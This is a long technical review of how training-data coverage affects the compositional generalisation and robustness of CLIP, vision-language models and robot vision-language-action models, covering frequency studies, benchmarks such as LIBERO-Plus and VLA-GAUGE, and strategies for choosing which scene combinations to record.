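Concepts appear at very uneven rates in web-scale datasets. Udandarao and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the concepts they studied hardly occur relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts also tend to be common, and the same ones rare, across all the web datasets they examined.

They then compared these frequencies with the accuracy of ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time a concept's frequency grew tenfold. For instance, if 1,000 images of a concept gave 50% accuracy and 10,000 gave 60%, reaching 70% would take 100,000. Pictures from 24 image generators improved with frequency in a similar way.

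The trend could also arise because common concepts are likely to have more training images that closely resemble the test images. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with concept frequency in the same way. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts. This second control helps because rare things are often harder to recognise for other reasons. For example, a wormsnake, one of their rare concepts, is harder to tell from other snakes than a dog is from a car.

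Those results concern single concepts. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a CLIP model on new combinations of objects, using photographs whose objects had each occurred in its training data, but never all together. The model had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, and succeeded if the right answer was among its top ten. It was about as good at finding photographs for new combinations as for familiar ones, but slightly worse at finding captions for new combinations than for familiar ones.

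Success depended on how common the separate objects were in the training data. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the objects' frequencies with a geometric mean, so an object seen 100 times and one seen a million times average 10,000. Success rose steadily with this average for both new and familiar combinations, in models trained on 3 million to 400 million images. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns to recognise objects independently of one another and that rare objects limit its performance. If so, a dataset needs enough images of each object, but not of each combination.

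However, some of the "new" combinations were probably familiar. An object counted as present in a training image only if the caption named it and a tagging program also found it. A photo of a dog beside a fridge with the caption "my dog" would not count as showing both. A photograph with five objects also counted as new if no training image had all five, even if every pair was common. The counting rule greatly affects how many samples count as new, since 17% to 44% of the test samples were new in the first task and 89% to 98% in the second, which Wiedemer and colleagues attribute to background objects that captions often omit. A model may also succeed without recognising the whole combination, because recognising only the fridge may be enough to rank the right photograph in its top ten.

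### Unusual pairs of common things

Qu and Xie used a finer measure and found a clear effect of combinations. They compared how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance. The measure is called *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))]

Two words that each occur in 1% of captions would appear together in 0.01% of captions by chance. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio of observed to expected frequency is 10 and the PMI is positive, while at 0.001% the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is negative. Dividing by the words' separate frequencies distinguishes an unusual pair of common words from a pair of rare words.

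Qu and Xie used an image generator to make 200,000 images, each pairing an object from ImageNet's list with one other thing. They then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict, than on the 5% with the highest. They describe this as a relative fall of 30%, which implies a drop from about 47% to 33%. An unusual pairing thus makes an object harder to recognise, but CLIP still recognises many objects in such pairings.

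The generator may draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of a second object onto real photographs and found a gap of 10 points. The model's answer therefore depends on what else is in the picture, though some of the gap may come from common pairs helping the model rather than unusual pairs hurting it. A pasted leash, for example, is a clue that the main object is a dog.

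Fine-tuning on such pasted images cut the gap on new ones from 10 points to 1, but made almost no difference on the generated images. Among four CLIP models trained on the same data, the largest had a gap of 13.4 points, only slightly below the smallest model's 14.8. The gap also carried over to a version of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 VLM, that Qu and Xie trained on CLIP features from LAION-400M. Its accuracy differed by 15 points between common and unusual pairs on each of two sets of open-ended questions.

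The apparent conflict between these findings and those of Wiedemer and colleagues may come from the difference in tasks. A model can find a photograph using any object in it, whereas Qu and Xie's test requires the model to name one particular object. CLIP could represent objects separately enough to find photographs while still using the objects that usually appear together as clues when naming one of them.

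### What frozen CLIP and DINO features contain

If web-scale training had made a model's features fully additive, two well-chosen combinations per value would be enough to label all the others. Uselis and colleagues tested this on frozen CLIP and on DINO, a family of models trained on images without labels or captions. They estimated one vector for each value from two combinations per value, then used these vectors to label new combinations.

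The results were well above chance but uneven. In every dataset, the best model scored above 90% on at least one factor. CLIP did best on colour, while the newer DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. In the MPI3D photographs, all the models were almost perfect on colour and worse on shape. The features are therefore partly additive, more so for some factors than others.

Uselis and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on varying shares of the combinations and tested them on the rest. The table shows results for their FunnySprites, abstract shapes with 14 values per factor, so guessing would give about 7%. The percentages at the top are the share of combinations in the probe's training data, not in the models' pretraining data. The last column uses a linear probe and the others use a small neural network.

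| Frozen model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% | 93%, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% | 79% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 80% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% | 86% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 76% |

Every model improved as the probe was trained on more combinations, so pretraining had not removed the need for coverage. CLIP came third at the highest coverage, behind both DINO models, even though it had learned from captions to link images with words for objects and properties. But Uselis and colleagues invented these shapes, and a model might do better on objects that are common on the web.

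Uselis and colleagues (2026) report that features are partly additive in CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Changes in different factors also moved the features in nearly perpendicular directions. The models that came closest to a fully additive, perpendicular structure were more accurate on unseen combinations. This agrees with the theory, though a generally better model could have both this structure and higher accuracy without one causing the other.

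### Tests of vision-language models in 2026

CLIP is an old model, and current VLMs recognise much more. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) separated a model's ability to recognise the parts of a scene from its ability to handle them together. In September 2026 they tested 15 models on photographs with matched pairs of captions. A model might first choose between "There is a sofa" and "There is a chair", then between two full descriptions that differ only in that word. Guessing gives 50% on either choice. They define *recognition* as accuracy on the short captions, and the *integration gap* as the fraction of that accuracy a model loses on the full captions.

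| Model | Recognition | Integration gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 (2021) | 69.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemma3-12B (2025) | 86.1% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 89.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 89.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B (2026) | 90.4% | 1.6% |

Most of the progress since CLIP has therefore come from better recognition of single objects, attributes and relations. Combining them lowered performance only slightly, even for CLIP. But Gandhi and colleagues used ordinary photographs and did not select for unusual combinations, so a small integration gap does not imply a small unseen-combination gap.

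Longer descriptions also remained difficult. When a model had to pick the correct caption from five, each extra attribute made attribute errors more likely, while extra objects or relations usually had much less effect. Extra objects affected the recent VLMs less than CLIP-like models when the error concerned an object, but extra attributes were still a clear problem.

Changes to the image itself cause much larger losses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 133 alterations, one at a time, to images from two general question sets. Most mild alterations did little harm, but the worst alteration lowered accuracy on MMBench, the more visual set, by 26 to 34 points depending on the model. Qwen3-VL-30B, released in 2025, fell from 90.7% to 61.3%. It would have scored 43.0% without any image, so the alteration removed more than half of the accuracy it gained from seeing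 the image.

Less noticeable changes sometimes did more harm than obvious ones. A mild distortion that resembles frosted glass lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Turning images upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 other alterations at their highest strength. Dark photographs are common on the web and upside-down ones are rare, so frequency could explain part of this pattern, but Saxena and colleagues did not count either kind in the training data. They also did not combine alterations, so their results cover only unusual values of one property at a time.

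Wu and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen models on scenes before and after edits to material, viewpoint, lighting or geometry, so the generations can be compared.

| Model family | Original scenes | Edited scenes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | 51.0% | 35.5% | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | 53.5% | 36.8% | 16.8 |
| Qwen3.6 (April 2026) | 64.3% | 40.1% | 24.1 |

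Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on edited scenes and by 13.3 points on the original scenes, so the gap between them widened. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the test included only large models from the Qwen3.6 family but both small and large models from the other two families.

Wu and colleagues report no such before-and-after scores for commercial models. On their full set of difficult scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, while Qwen3.5-35B scored 58.1%. These totals partly reflect the answer format, which limited answers to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and, for some tasks, required a box that overlapped the correct one almost perfectly. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of all 16 models on spatial multiple-choice questions, at 80.3%, but scored only 30.5% when it had to locate a target. The box requirement does not fully explain GPT-5.5's low total, because the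 model also had the lowest score on questions about the state of objects, at 38.9%.

*4MT-VLM*, the September 2026 test of recognising places from new viewpoints, gives a clearer result for a newer commercial model. GPT-5.6 Luna was right in every trial where the viewpoint stayed the same, but in only 31% of those where it turned by at least 45 degrees. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39% on turned views. When the wrong options differed more from the right one, the scores rose to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models have some ability to match a scene across viewpoints. The models did worst at 135 degrees rather than 180, which may mean they compare the new view with something like a mirror image of the old one.

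### Closing the gap or moving it

There is a reasonable case that scale is closing the gap. CLIP handles many combinations of objects that never appear together in its training captions, and recent VLMs recognise the parts of a scene far better than CLIP does. Udandarao and colleagues also tested 40 CLIP models on photographs they collected of 290 rare concepts. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. The small losses of the strongest closed models in *Lost in Reality* also support this case.

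The argument that more data shifts the gap without closing it depends on how accuracy rises with concept frequency. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in images of a concept, and a common concept scores 80% while one that is 1,000 times rarer scores 50%. A dataset ten times larger with the same mix would raise these scores to 90% and 60%, leaving the gap at 30 points. The gap would shrink only if the dataset grew more than a hundredfold, because the common concept would by then have reached 100%. Concepts too rare to appear in the original dataset would also start to appear in the larger one, with the lowest accuracy.

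The two cases are compatible because accuracy on any particular rare combination can keep rising while models continue to fail on still rarer ones. Such failures can be acceptable in a photo search engine that returns poor results for "electric cheese", but not in a self-driving car that fails to detect a baby in the road.

Scale seems to help a great deal with combinations of ordinary objects, perhaps because web images show most common objects in many surroundings. The results for viewpoint are much worse, though they come from newer models. People usually photograph things from a few convenient angles, so collecting more photographs may add few unusual views. No frequency study has tested this explanation, because captions rarely record the angle.

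### Why undisclosed data prevent a clean test

Researchers can measure how much a model's accuracy drops on unseen combinations only if they know which combinations its training data contained. Finding this out is laborious but possible for models trained on LAION-400M, and impossible for commercial models whose makers keep their data secret. If a commercial model recognises a cow on a beach, it may have combined what it learned separately about cows and beaches, or it may have been trained on thousands of images of cows on beaches. A failure is also ambiguous, because the training data may have included too few such images, or the model may have failed to learn from many.

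Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training images. Even when a VLM's own training data are public, its image encoder may have been trained on undisclosed data, as is the case for the standard LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. Qu and Xie also tested this version, using pair frequencies from LAION-400M in place of the undisclosed ones. Accuracy rose with PMI in almost the same way, and the gaps were 10 and 13 points on the two sets of questions. Public data can therefore be used to estimate which pairs are generally common in undisclosed data, but not to determine whether a particular combination was absent, especially if a company has added rendered or specially commissioned images.

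Undisclosed training data can distort the measured robustness gap. Wu and colleagues took many of their images from public datasets. If a model had trained on the originals, its score on the unedited images would be too high, and the gap would look larger than it is. If it had trained on similar edited images, the gap would look smaller.

A clean test would compare two models trained on sets of public images that differ only in coverage. Researchers would remove every image of certain combinations from one set, using both the pictures and the captions to find them, and replace those images with others of the same objects. The difference in accuracy on the removed combinations would show how much coverage contributed at that scale.

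## Robots tested and trained under combined changes

Robot simulators avoid part of this problem because the software sets every property of the scene, so researchers don't have to guess it from a caption. They can change the camera angle, dim the light, or do both, and count how often a simulated robot finishes its task. They also fine-tune the models on a known set of demonstrations, although most of the models were first pretrained on much larger collections.

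Most of the models are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Many of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Several VLAs succeed on more than 95% of attempts when the scenes look like those in their training data.

### One change at a time

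*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven properties of these tasks and tested ten models. The table shows success rates for π0, OpenVLA-OFT, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the robot's wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
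| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

New camera viewpoints and starting positions reduced performance the most. The wrist camera helps with new viewpoints because only the outside camera is repositioned, so the model still has one familiar view.

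The small losses from rewording instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually picked up the original one. The model had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene and ignored the instruction, so rewording it made little difference. Moving the target object also reduced several models' performance much more than adding clutter around it did, which suggests that they had memorised where the object usually is.

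### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues then applied the changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition. They left out rewording because the model uses instructions so little. To judge whether a pair does more harm than the separate effects of its two changes combined, they had to predict how often the robot would succeed if the changes did not interact.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with only the first or only the second, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Suppose each condition gets the same number of trials, and we keep only the successful ones. Dividing each rate by *T*, the sum of all four, gives the share of the successes that come from that condition. Fei and colleagues define the gap as the covariance of the two changes among these successes:

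Δ = p₁₁ − (p₁₀ + p₁₁)(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

Here p₁₁ is the share of successes with both changes, and the brackets are the shares with the first change and with the second. Because the four shares add up to 1, multiplying out the brackets leaves a simpler form:

Δ = p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / *T*²

The gap is therefore negative exactly when s₁₁ is less than s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀. This comparison assumes that, without an interaction, each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present.

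OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time with no change, 59.7% with a new viewpoint and 76.7% with image noise. For both changes together, this baseline predicts 59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1 = 47%. Another reasonable baseline adds the two drops, of 37.4 and 20.4 points, and predicts 39%. If the robot succeeded 43% of the time, the interaction would look harmful against the first baseline and helpful against the second.

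The real results contain cases like this. The predictions below use the pairwise experiment's own single-change scores, which differ slightly from those above, and the 97.1% for unchanged scenes.

| Pair of changes | Actual success | Predicted by multiplying | Predicted by adding the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 37.7% | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| Background and noise | 51.1% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
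| Layout and lighting | 57.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| Camera and noise | 36.7% | 42.2% | 31.7% |
| Camera and starting position | 19.1% | 23.1% | −0.7% |

Multiplying is the better choice because adding the drops can predict a success rate below zero. All 15 pairs did worse than multiplying predicts, by 3.4 to 12.9 points, and the gap was statistically significant for 12 of them. If Fei and colleagues had added the drops instead, eight of the 15 pairs would have done better than predicted.

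Most of the loss can be explained by the separate effects of each change, although they conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable". Pairs of changes lowered success by 57 points on average, and multiplying the separate effects accounts for 50 of those points. The formula also makes the size of the problem hard to see. It gives a gap of only −0.008 for camera and noise, where the robot fell 5.5 points short.

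### Following each starting state through every test

Both baselines are limited because they use only average success rates. Suppose a robot succeeds from 75% of starting states under a new viewpoint and from 75% under dim light. The share of states from which it succeeds under both changes, applied one at a time, is 75% if the same quarter of states causes both failures, but only 50% if the failures fall on different quarters. Multiplying the two rates gives 56%, so this estimate of success under the combined changes can be too low or too high even if the changes never interact.

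Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, avoided this by following individual starting states. They took ten starting states for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks and ran each one under six changes separately, then under all six at once. The changes were to the camera, the lighting, the starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the arm's movements and the wording of the instructions. They tested six models this way at three levels of severity.

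The models tended to fail from the same starting states under different changes. When the six changes were applied separately, five of the models succeeded under all six from more starting states than multiplying the success rates would predict, at every level of severity. The sixth model almost never succeeded under the combined changes, mainly because rewording alone was enough to make it fail.

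At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined test in 13.5% of states. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Because these shares are nearly equal, the combined success rate was almost the same as the share of states in which the model passed every separate test, even though the two results differed in more than a quarter of states.

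This result uses a different baseline from the LIBERO-Plus result for the same model, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Fei and colleagues predict the combined success rate by assuming that each change removes a fixed fraction of successes, while Sawada and Kasahara require a state to pass six separate runs. A model that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to any change has six chances to fail in the separate runs but only one in the combined run, which makes Sawada and Kasahara's baseline easier to match.

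Some other models did worse than the second baseline. VLA-JEPA scored 11 points below it at medium severity. At mild severity it failed only 13% of the combined tests, but three-quarters of those failures came from states in which it had passed when each change was tested separately.

Some of these reversals may be close calls that could go either way. A small change in an image can alter the robot's grip, and a slightly different grip can decide whether a can slips. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three models whose outputs are partly random, and the rates of both kinds of reversal changed by less than three points. The rates are therefore stable, but close calls would also occur at a stable rate. This makes the net loss better evidence of a harmful interaction than the number of reversals, although the net loss varied more between runs. For π0.5 at medium severity, it was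 7 points in the first run and 3 in the second.

### Larger combinations

With more than a few factors, testing every combination becomes impractical even in a simulator, so the choice of combinations affects the result. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) chose combinations meant to hurt performance. They first tested 268 settings of 33 scene and robot properties, one at a time, on 18 scenes with two models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, the latter designed to reason before acting. For each property, they kept the settings that hurt performance most or best separated the two models.

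They then combined these settings, rejected any combination that reduced both models' performance to zero and, of the rest, kept those that most lowered the performance of both. One of these combinations used a single category of change, one used two categories and one used all three. They tested 12 models on 270 scenes under each combination. The *robustness score* is the percentage of its normal performance that a model keeps.

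| Categories | What changes | Number of factors | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Errors in the arm's movements, its starting state | 2 | 16.5 |
| Control and spatial | Errors in the arm's movements, object size, image shift, vertical camera shift | 4 | 8.5 |
| Control, spatial and visual | Errors in the arm's movements, object size, image shift, background, blocked parts of the image, light direction, object colour, image noise | 8 | 2.9 |

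The score falls as categories are added, but the number of factors doubles each time, so the fall cannot be attributed to mixing categories. The fall is also slower than multiplying the factors' effects would predict. If two factors leave 16.5% of performance, four equally harmful ones should leave 16.5% of 16.5%, or 2.7%, but the actual figure was 8.5%. This comparison is rough because the factors are not equally harmful, but the averages provide no evidence that larger combinations do more harm than their factors' separate effects would predict.

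Two models also account for much of the first drop. Between the first and second combinations, X-VLA fell from 52.4 to 3.5 and π0.5 from 43.0 to 17.7, while the average for the other ten fell from about 10 to 8. Most of the models performed poorly even on unchanged scenes, which were new to them. The 12 models succeeded on those scenes 22.3% of the time on average, and a model that keeps 8.5% of that rate succeeds about once in 50 attempts.

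Xiao and colleagues looked for harmful combinations, so their scores don't estimate how robots would do under typical ones. The scores are closer to results from the worst-case tests that Yuille and Liu wanted for self-driving cars.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports a larger drop. Five models succeeded 69.6% to 99.2% of the time under each of four separate changes, but only 9.2% to 12.9% of the time under three combinations of them. For one pair of changes, if the two effects multiplied, π0.5 would have succeeded 69% of the time, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. None of the other experiments found an interaction nearly this large.

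The similarity of the scores is suspicious. The five models have very different designs, and their scores differed by up to 18 points under single changes, yet all five scored close to 12.5% under combined changes. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so a model would score 12.5% if it always succeeded on one and always failed on the other seven, as it might if the combined changes made those seven impossible. Reviewers checked the benchmark's 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds, but each of those tasks had only one change. Until someone completes the combined tasks, for example by steering the arm by hand, scores on them are weak evidence about the models.

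*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) includes the most extreme condition, which applies all of its changes at once. The benchmark has 28 tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 kinds of disturbance, covering appearance, instructions and the size and position of objects. An all-changes condition is useful as a final check on a model that has passed every other test, but a failure does not show which of the changes caused it. It also requires a model that does well without the changes. With two arms and no changes, π0.5 succeeded only 12.6% of the time, so its success rate could not drop much further.

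The results for single changes are more informative, and they favour broad pretraining. Changes in appearance lowered the success of ACT, a small model with no robot pretraining, by about 29% on average, and π0.5's by 8% to 10%. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to π0.5's pretraining and its much larger image encoder, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

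They also compared the simulator with a real robot, using ACT on five tasks. Simulated success rates predicted real ones only moderately well, with an *R*² of 0.49. The fraction of normal performance that ACT kept under each change matched better, differing between simulation and the real robot by 12.3 percentage points on average. But every real test changed one thing at a time, so it remains uncertain whether simulators accurately predict the effects of combined changes.

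### What extra data repaired

Fei and colleagues also tested whether more varied data would fix the weaknesses they had found. They fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes. They made most of these demonstrations by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements under new conditions. The last column shows how the new data related to each test.

| Change | Before | After | In the new data |
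|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes, at angles 5° from the test angles |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes, at other settings |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Extra objects, but no moved targets |
| Arm's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes, with new wordings |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes, with new textures |
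| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes, at other settings |

The gain for camera changes is very large, but the test angles were so close to the training angles that the model only had to interpolate. The result supports the idea that training data does not need to cover every value of a continuous factor, but it does not show that the model can handle viewpoints far from those it was trained on.

When the arm started from a different position, the success rate rose by only 8.6 points, to 30.3%, because the new data did not vary the starting position. This is probably hard to avoid when the data comes from replaying old demonstrations, since a recorded movement still works when the light changes but misses the object if the arm starts somewhere else. The result is also no better than the 31.9% of the standard OpenVLA-OFT, which was not trained on the extra data. Madan and colleagues similarly found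 in rendered rooms that training on one kind of variety helped little with another.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* independently tested the same retrained model, with less encouraging results. Under 22 kinds of change present from the start of a task, the retrained model succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the version without the extra data. Under 20 kinds that began while the robot was moving, the figures were 63.8% and 64.3%. There was no gain on average, although even a small gain would not be surprising given that many of these changes had no counterpart in the retraining data.

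Even the improvement for cameras did not carry over fully. On the two test tasks from one of LIBERO's groups, both versions scored 0% under a fixed camera change. The new camera position may have been further from the training angles. If so, robustness to camera changes holds only within a range of angles, and a dataset has to cover the angles the robot will encounter.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* supports the same conclusion with a smaller training run. It fine-tuned π0.5 on ten demonstrations from each of eight tasks, with five kinds of change, and then tested the model on other tasks.

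| Change | π0.5 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the arm's path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| State of the robot | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Position of the object | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Position of its destination | 71.0% | 73.2% |

The average rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, but gains on obstacles accounted for about 15 of the 22 points. A few demonstrations were enough for learning to go around an obstacle, which evidently transfers well between tasks, while learning to cope with a differently placed camera transferred much less well.

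### Single changes or combinations in the training data

Xiao and colleagues used π0.5 to test whether demonstrations with several changes at once are more useful than demonstrations with one, which none of the retraining runs above did. They started with 56 scenes in which all 12 models had failed every time under combined changes, used 45 for training and kept 11 for testing. The training scenes had the four-factor combination from the table above. For each training scene, they also made four variants, each with a new value for one of the four factors, and recorded 50 successful demonstrations of each version. This gave 11,250 demonstrations.

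Fine-tuning on demonstrations with combined changes raised the robustness score on the test scenes by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning on the larger set of LIBERO-Plus demonstrations, which change one factor at a time, raised it by 10.9 points. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for training on data that targets combinations of changes.

The test scenes shared no tasks or layouts with the training scenes, so what the model learned did transfer to new scenes. But both sets had the same four changes, with settings from the same lists of harmful values. The experiment therefore measures whether robustness to a familiar combination of changes carries over to new tasks and layouts, not compositional generalisation.

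The comparison with single changes is not fair either. The LIBERO-Plus data lack two of the four factors in the test, changes in the target object's size and errors in the arm's movements. Part of the 21-point difference must come from this, perhaps most of it. A fairer comparison would use two datasets with the same four factors and the same number of demonstrations, one varying the factors singly and the other varying them together. Still, the 10.9-point gain shows that data with single changes can help with a combination that the data never contained.

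### Choosing which combinations to record

Covering more scene changes on a real robot takes visible manual work, because someone has to move the table, swap the objects and guide the arm through every demonstration. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several orders for making these changes. They measured effort by the number of times a person has to change a factor, such as the object or the table height, so changing both together counts as two.

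The table applies their main patterns to four objects and four table heights, counting changes from the first scene onwards.

| Pattern | Procedure | Combinations | Factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Record every combination | 16 | 15 |
| Diagonal | Change both factors each time, always to unused values | 4 | 6 |
| L | Change one factor at a time from a fixed base scene | 7 | 7 |
| Stair | Change the factors in turn and keep the earlier changes | 7 | 6 |

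In Stair, the second scene has a new object, the third has that object at a new height, the fourth has another new object at that height, and so on, making the steps across the grid that give Stair its name. The number of scenes saved compared with Complete grows quickly with the number of factors. For five factors with four values each, Complete needs 1,024 scenes, one for each combination, while Stair needs 16.

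The formula from Uselis and colleagues also gives 16 as the smallest number of scenes that could determine an additive representation of this grid. The 16 scenes contain only 70 of the 160 possible pairs of values, so Stair relies even more on the model's ability to combine factors than a set covering every pair would.

L contains as many pairs as Stair, but its scenes are less varied because each differs from the base scene in at most one factor. A new scene that has no value in common with the base scene shares at most one of its five values with any scene in L, but at least two with some scene in Stair. In experiments by Camposampiero and colleagues, accuracy mostly rose with this kind of overlap, so Stair should have an advantage.

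Diagonal has the more basic problem that each object appears at only one height. Its four combinations are therefore unconnected, like the two separate blocks of colours and shapes in the earlier example. A model can handle the missing combinations only if it has learned elsewhere to separate the effects of object and height.

Gao and colleagues tested these patterns in simulation on picking up an object and opening a door, varying five factors, including camera position and table texture. Stair, L and Diagonal generally did better than the same number of demonstrations in randomly chosen scenes. Random choice eventually covers everything, but some of the effort of changing factors goes to values that the data already include.

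Researchers tested a model on a real robot in 90 settings that required it to combine familiar values. The results depended on both the new demonstrations and BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations.

| New demonstrations | With BridgeData V2 | Successes in 90 settings | Success in entirely new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied by one of these patterns | Yes | 59 | 77.5% |
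| Varied by one of these patterns | No | 28 | 27.5% |
| Not varied | Yes | 22 | 2.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that, outside a simulator, training on a small share of the combinations can be enough. The amount of new data was the same with and without variation, so the difference between 59 and 22 comes from which scenes the demonstrations showed. The result also supports the theory's distinction between learning a representation and using one, because a few combinations helped a model much more when it had already learned from many other robot scenes.

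However, BridgeData V2 may already contain some of the test combinations, or scenes very like them. The best model still failed in 31 of the 90 settings, although each individual value in them had appeared in training. Some factors are likely to combine less easily than others. Table texture affects only what the robot sees, but table height also affects how far the arm must reach, so the right movement depends on height and object position together.

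Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, extend this approach from a fixed pattern to repeated rounds of collection. Their method, F-ACIL, describes a scene by three groups of factors. The object factors are texture, shape and size. The action factors are the object's starting position and orientation, rather than the robot's path, because a robot can usually complete a task along many different paths. The environment factors include brightness, shadows and clutter.

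The first round of object data follows the diagonal of a grid of textures and shapes, so each texture appears with only one shape. The team records an equal number of demonstrations for each of these four combinations, then measures success across the grid to decide what to record next. This could overcome the weakness of diagonal data, which is that the model may tie a texture to a shape. Failures on combinations without demonstrations would show where this has happened, and adding a few combinations could link the original pairs through shared textures and shapes.

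In real tasks that involved moving objects or opening and closing things, F-ACIL improved performance by more than 45% with five to ten times fewer demonstrations than collection without the method. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues also found that the mix of factors mattered and had to be adjusted from round to round. F-ACIL both spreads the data across factors and responds to the model's failures, and the main comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Recording more demonstrations of whatever the robot got wrong, without considering factors, might achieve part of the same gain.

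## Training models to reason about what they see

The training data discussed so far were meant to show a model more kinds of scene. An alternative is to teach it steps that apply to any scene, such as finding the relevant objects, working out how they relate and deriving the answer. In *Explain Before You Answer*, Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025) explicitly present this as a response to the coverage problem. They argue that a model that goes straight from image and question to answer has to train on a rapidly growing number of combinations, whereas one that reasons in steps can learn basic skills once and reuse them.

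Their example is a monitor on a desk. A model that can find monitors, find desks and judge whether one thing is on top of another should recognise this scene even if it never saw the two together. With 100 kinds of object and 10 relations, there are 100,000 possible statements of the form "a monitor is on a desk", but a model could cover them by learning only 110 concepts. Uselis and colleagues also start from the problem that training data contains too few combinations, but they propose more diverse data rather than reasoning.

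Like the theory of additive representations, this argument assumes that each part already works in every scene. If a model can't recognise a monitor from behind, interpreting "on top of" correctly won't help it find one seen from that angle. The steps could therefore remove the need to train on every pairing of objects and relations, but the training data would still have to show objects from many angles and in many kinds of light.

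### What a reasoning label adds

Some of the systems in the survey by Ke, Hsu and colleagues use separate vision tools. Others are single models that write out their intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Training these models requires a different kind of label.

Suppose two photographs show a kitchen island from opposite sides. In the first, a kettle stands to the left of the sink. In the second, a box hides the kettle, and the question is which side of the sink it is on from there. The same photographs and question could have any of these labels:

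| Kind of label | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Right. |
| Reasoning in text | The first photo shows the kettle to the left of the sink. The second shows the island from the opposite side, so left and right swap. The kettle is on the right. |
| Reasoning tied to image regions | In the first photo, the kettle is at (120, 200, 180, 270) and the sink is at (260, 210, 400, 290), so the kettle is on the left. In the second, the sink is at (240, 205, 380, 285), seen from the opposite side, so left and right swap. The kettle is on the right. |

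The numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box around each object, in pixels.

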